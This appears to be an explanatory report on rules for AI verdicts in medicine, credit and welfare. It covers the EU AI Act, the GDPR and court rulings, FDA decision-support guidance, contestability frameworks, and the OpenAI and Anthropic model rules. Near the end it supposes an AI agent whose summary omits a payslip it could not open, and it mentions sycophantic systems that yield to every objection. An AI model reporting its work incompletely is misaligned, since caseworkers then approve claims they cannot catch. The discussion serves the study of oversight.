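Fear of a lawsuit can push doctors towards agreeing with an AI system. Rules about how AI systems present their verdicts could counteract this by giving decision makers something to check. Lawmakers, regulators, researchers and AI companies have all written or proposed such rules. Most require information about the AI system or the power to reject its output, but evidence about the individual case would be more helpful for spotting a wrong verdict.

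### Information and oversight under the EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for welfare benefits, and many medical devices. The law distinguishes between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, such as banks or hospitals, which use it.

Under Article 13, providers must give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. A doctor who knows that a system often errs on children's scans has a reason to check a child's result more carefully. But the instructions go to the hospital, and the doctor may never see them. Article 13 also does not specify which measure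 of accuracy providers should report. The haemorrhage detector in the earlier example was right about most scans although most of its alarms were false, and only the second fact would help a radiologist judge an alarm.

Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly oblige a provider to give reasons for each verdict.

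Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it in any situation, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

Reviewers need the power to override a verdict. The radiologists who used the haemorrhage detector already had that power, but a third of them felt legally vulnerable when they used it. Knowing about automation bias does not show a reviewer which verdicts are wrong, and a reviewer who doubts every verdict equally will reject many correct ones. Article 14 also mentions only overreliance, although clinicians in the Kenyan trial rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

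It is also unclear how anyone would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that regulators still lack clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own automation bias. One direct test, which Article 14 does not require, would be to slip known wrong verdicts into a normal workload and count how many right and wrong verdicts people follow.

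When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 lets the deployer act on the match only if at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 9%, but if the second just endorses the first one's answer, the figure stays at 30%. Independent checking also rejects more true matches. If each checker confirms 90% of them, both will confirm only 81%. "Separately" suggests independent judgement, but Article 14 does not specify whether the second checker may see the first one's answer.

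Overseers also need to know enough to judge a verdict. The Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI understood it sufficiently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment now requires organisations only to help staff develop that understanding, not to guarantee any particular level.

The same amendment, which the European Union published in July 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 14.

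| High-risk system | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for credit, welfare, employment and other listed uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by those dates | Only if their design later changes significantly |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

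A bank that keeps an old scoring system largely unchanged could therefore remain outside these rules for years.

### Rights of the people a decision affects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

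In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every verdict. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

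The ruling gives organisations a reason to make human review more than a formality. But how often staff follow the scores does not show whether the organisation has done this, because staff who override scores at random can follow them as often as staff who override the incorrect ones. The ruling also does not require a bank to give its staff anything to check, and an employee who receives a score without reasons has little basis for disagreeing with it.

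Affected people can also demand an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that they are entitled to learn how a system used their data. The court suggested that telling them how different data would have changed the result could be enough.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the listed uses, such as credit and welfare, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. The research programme AlgoSoc notes that it applies only where the GDPR does not already give such a right. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

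By its wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it. However, the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, and every system now in use predates December 2027. The Article 86 right may therefore have little practical effect until then.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act helps people after a decision has been made about them. It could also help the decision maker indirectly, because a caseworker who will have to explain the AI's role has a reason to understand it before deciding. But the caseworker could also satisfy a claimant with a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict.

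### American rules on medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports medical decisions as a device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one published three weeks earlier. To avoid regulation as a device, the software must:

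1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
2. work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines;
3. support health professionals or give them recommendations;
4. enable them to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

In the lung nodule example from the start, an AI system that examines the CT scan and recommends a biopsy is a device. If a radiologist has described the nodule and the software only reads that description, the same recommendation could fall outside device regulation, provided the doctor can see its basis.

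Whether software meets the third condition depends on the form of its verdict. The FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or not, but does not count a specific diagnosis or instruction as a "recommendation". For example, software that ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the condition, but software that names one treatment does not. Since January 2026, however, the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules against software that meets the other conditions and gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law or defined how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

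In one of the FDA's examples, the software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software must therefore rule out the alternatives before the doctor sees the result, a judgement that is hard to separate from the doctor's own. If it wrongly rules out a disease, that disease will not appear on the screen. But a list is not clearly safer, because the radiologists who received ranked lists from GPT-4 followed wrong diagnoses more often than those who received a single diagnosis.

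The fourth condition comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring information that can show a verdict is wrong. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the data it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how well it performed. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

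One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options for patients with a chronic lung disease, based on their age and how many steps they walk each day. The display compares the patient's steps over time with those of similar patients and shows how many days of data are missing. A doctor who sees that ten days are missing can ask whether the patient was too breathless to walk or just forgot to wear the tracker. In another example, software ranks cancer drugs and identifies the clinical studies that most closely match the patient. The doctor can check whether those studies included people with the patient's other illnesses.

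The FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods to meet the fourth condition. It covers what the software displays, not what doctors do with it. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not require them to show that doctors reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The experiments on explanations found that people can receive accurate reasons and still follow a wrong verdict.

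Third, the conditions define which software falls outside device regulation, so they do not govern the software that remains regulated. A brain haemorrhage detector is a device whether or not it gives reasons, because it analyses images. So is software that supports urgent decisions, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. The agency cites a 2004 conference paper for its view that time pressure increases automation bias. Both kinds of software may be sold under the device rules, which can include FDA review before sale, but this guidance does not require them to give the doctor anything to check.

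### Designs for contestability

Researchers have proposed designs that would make verdicts easier to challenge. Marco Almada argued in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that developers should plan from the beginning for the right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR, an approach called contestability by design. Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined earlier proposals into a broader framework in *Contestable AI by Design*. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan wrote about professionals, such as lawyers, who use software in their own work. Freiesleben, Meding and König gave the most precise definition of a contestable decision in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026).

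| Framework | Whom it mainly serves | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Almada | Decision subjects | Human intervention and a way to contest, planned from the start |
| Alfrink and colleagues | Both | Controls for staff, explanations, human review on request, tools for outside scrutiny |
| Kluttz and colleagues | Decision makers | Ways to probe and correct the system during the work |
| Freiesleben and colleagues | Decision subjects | Evidence that a particular decision is wrong |

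The first three frameworks mostly concern where and how people can challenge a system. A caseworker with a button for correcting the system still has to know when to press it. Freiesleben and colleagues address this by defining what counts as an error.

They distinguish two kinds of mistake. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. A model gives one applicant 84% because the bank's records still include a debt that the applicant has paid off. With the correct record, the chance would be 93%. The bank has misjudged what the facts warrant, which makes the decision "epistemically contestable". A second applicant has an 85% chance based on accurate records, so the refusal follows the bank's rule. But this applicant would have repaid the loan, which makes the decision "normatively contestable". The second kind of mistake is harder to demonstrate, because the applicant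 needs evidence that the model left out, such as a contract for a better-paid job.

Freiesleben and colleagues then argue that common explanation methods cannot establish either kind of error. One such method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €10 more a month. The refusal seems arbitrary, because two such similar people should probably receive the same answer. But the mistake could be approving the applicant with the slightly higher income, in which case the refusal was right. The explanation suggests that one of the two decisions is wrong without showing which. This is a problem for the Court of Justice's suggestion that such an explanation could be enough, at least if its purpose is to help people contest a decision.

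They propose three kinds of evidence instead:

- A wrong fact in the record that changes the verdict when someone corrects it. To find out, people need to see their data and try other values in the model.
- Relevant evidence the model did not consider. A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay.
- Disagreement between equally good models.

The third can put a number on the doubt. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose seven of ten such models would refuse a loan and three would approve it. If refusal is correct, three of the ten are wrong, and if approval is correct, seven are. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. The general rule is

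chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse).

The rule assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the bank has no reason to prefer the model it chose. Agreement among the models also doesn't establish that a decision is right, because all ten could be wrong, for example if they learned from the same biased records.

Freiesleben and colleagues designed this evidence for decision subjects, but a caseworker could use it before making the decision, and may be better placed to do so because they can often open the file, phone an employer or ask the claimant for a missing document. It is unclear whether the evidence would make caseworkers more selective. In the experiments described earlier, neither disagreement between AIs nor tools showing the smallest change that would reverse a verdict clearly had that effect. Pointing out a wrong entry in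 the record looks more promising because it gives the caseworker a particular fact to check.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring contestability with a score from 0 to 1 that combines eight properties, including traceability, outside audits and ease of challenge. On the openness property, a system earns one point if only experts can contest its output and two if many kinds of people can. That makes sense for protecting the people a decision affects, but it penalises a tool meant only for doctors.

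The score is a poor measure of whether people catch errors because it judges the quality of explanations by users' ratings. The doctors who judged chest X-rays liked written explanations best, even though these led them to follow more wrong suggestions. A related formula by Moreira and colleagues includes the success rate of challenges for the least successful group. This would reveal a system that only experts can challenge successfully, but a system that changed its verdict after every objection would also have a success rate of 100%. As with a sycophantic chatbot, the success rate is informative only alongside the share of challenges that were justified.

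### Rules that AI companies write for their models

Most of these laws and frameworks concern systems built for a particular purpose. Doctors and caseworkers can also ask a general-purpose chatbot, and the form of its answer depends partly on its developer's intentions. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies use these documents to shape their models, but neither document guarantees how a model will behave.

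The 2025 versions of the Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible but does not settle when a model should hedge. If the five outcomes were worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a model would never need to hedge, because it would score best by answering confidently whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong and declining otherwise. If a confident wrong answer instead scored −4, hedging would be best whenever the chance of being right was between 50% and 83%. The harsher penalty seems more suitable for medicine, where a confident error can injure someone.

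The ranking also assumes that hedges help the reader, which depends on whether the model hedges mostly when it is wrong and whether the reader can check the answer. Those versions of the Model Spec favoured expressing doubt in ordinary words by default, with percentages only on request. Ordinary words keep the conversation natural, but readers may interpret "probably" differently from how the model uses it, as they do with radiologists.

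The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution calls for Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", a criticism similar to the one radiologists make of colleagues who hedge to avoid commitment. It also favours helping users to reason for themselves over making them dependent on Claude. When Claude thinks a user is making a mistake, it should raise the concern but respect the user's decision. Both companies' documents oppose sycophancy. These aims are useful to anyone who has to question a verdict, but neither document sets a measurable standard for how often users should be able to catch the model's errors.

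Both documents also cover what a model leaves out. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do in a task. The Model Spec rules out deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. This matters more as people hand whole tasks to AI agents and see only a summary. Suppose an agent has to check a benefit claim against three payslips, cannot open one of them, and reports that the claimant's income is below the limit without mentioning the unopened payslip. The caseworker can confirm the figures from the other two and still approve a claim that should have failed.

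If the agent accidentally left the unopened payslip out of its report, it would not break the Model Spec's rule as written, but it would mislead the caseworker just as much, and the caseworker could not easily notice. An organisation could look for such omissions by removing a necessary file from some tasks and counting how often the agent's report mentions that the file is missing.
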